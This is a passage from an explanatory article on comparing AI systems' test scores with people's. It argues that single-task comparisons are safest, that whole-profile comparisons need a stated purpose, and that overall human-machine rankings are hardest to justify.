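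Evolution also affects which tasks appear in tests. Prunty and colleagues note that employers look for specialist skills because they can assume that every adult applicant has the basic ones. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner knows that a child who has run behind a parked van still exists. This understanding, called object permanence, was the weakest of the eight dimensions among the six AI systems. A test designed for people can therefore leave out the tasks on which a machine would do worst.

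### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons on a single task are the safest. If Ana and the AI assistant did the same sums in the same time without other tools, the assistant's 95 and Ana's 50 show that it was better at those sums, but not that it would be better at sorting out her tax.

Comparing whole profiles is reasonable for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether a person or a machine should answer a company's letters. The purpose determines which columns matter and which tools to allow. But the comparison also requires checking that the scores predict good work for both machines and people. So far, there is much better evidence that profiles predict performance when comparing language models with one another than when comparing them with people.

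An overall ranking of people and machines is the hardest comparison to justify, because it requires all three conditions and usually a choice of weights. The weights would hardly matter for a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks even then. "As intelligent as the average person" would have no clear meaning for a system that was far above most people in some faculties and below them in others.
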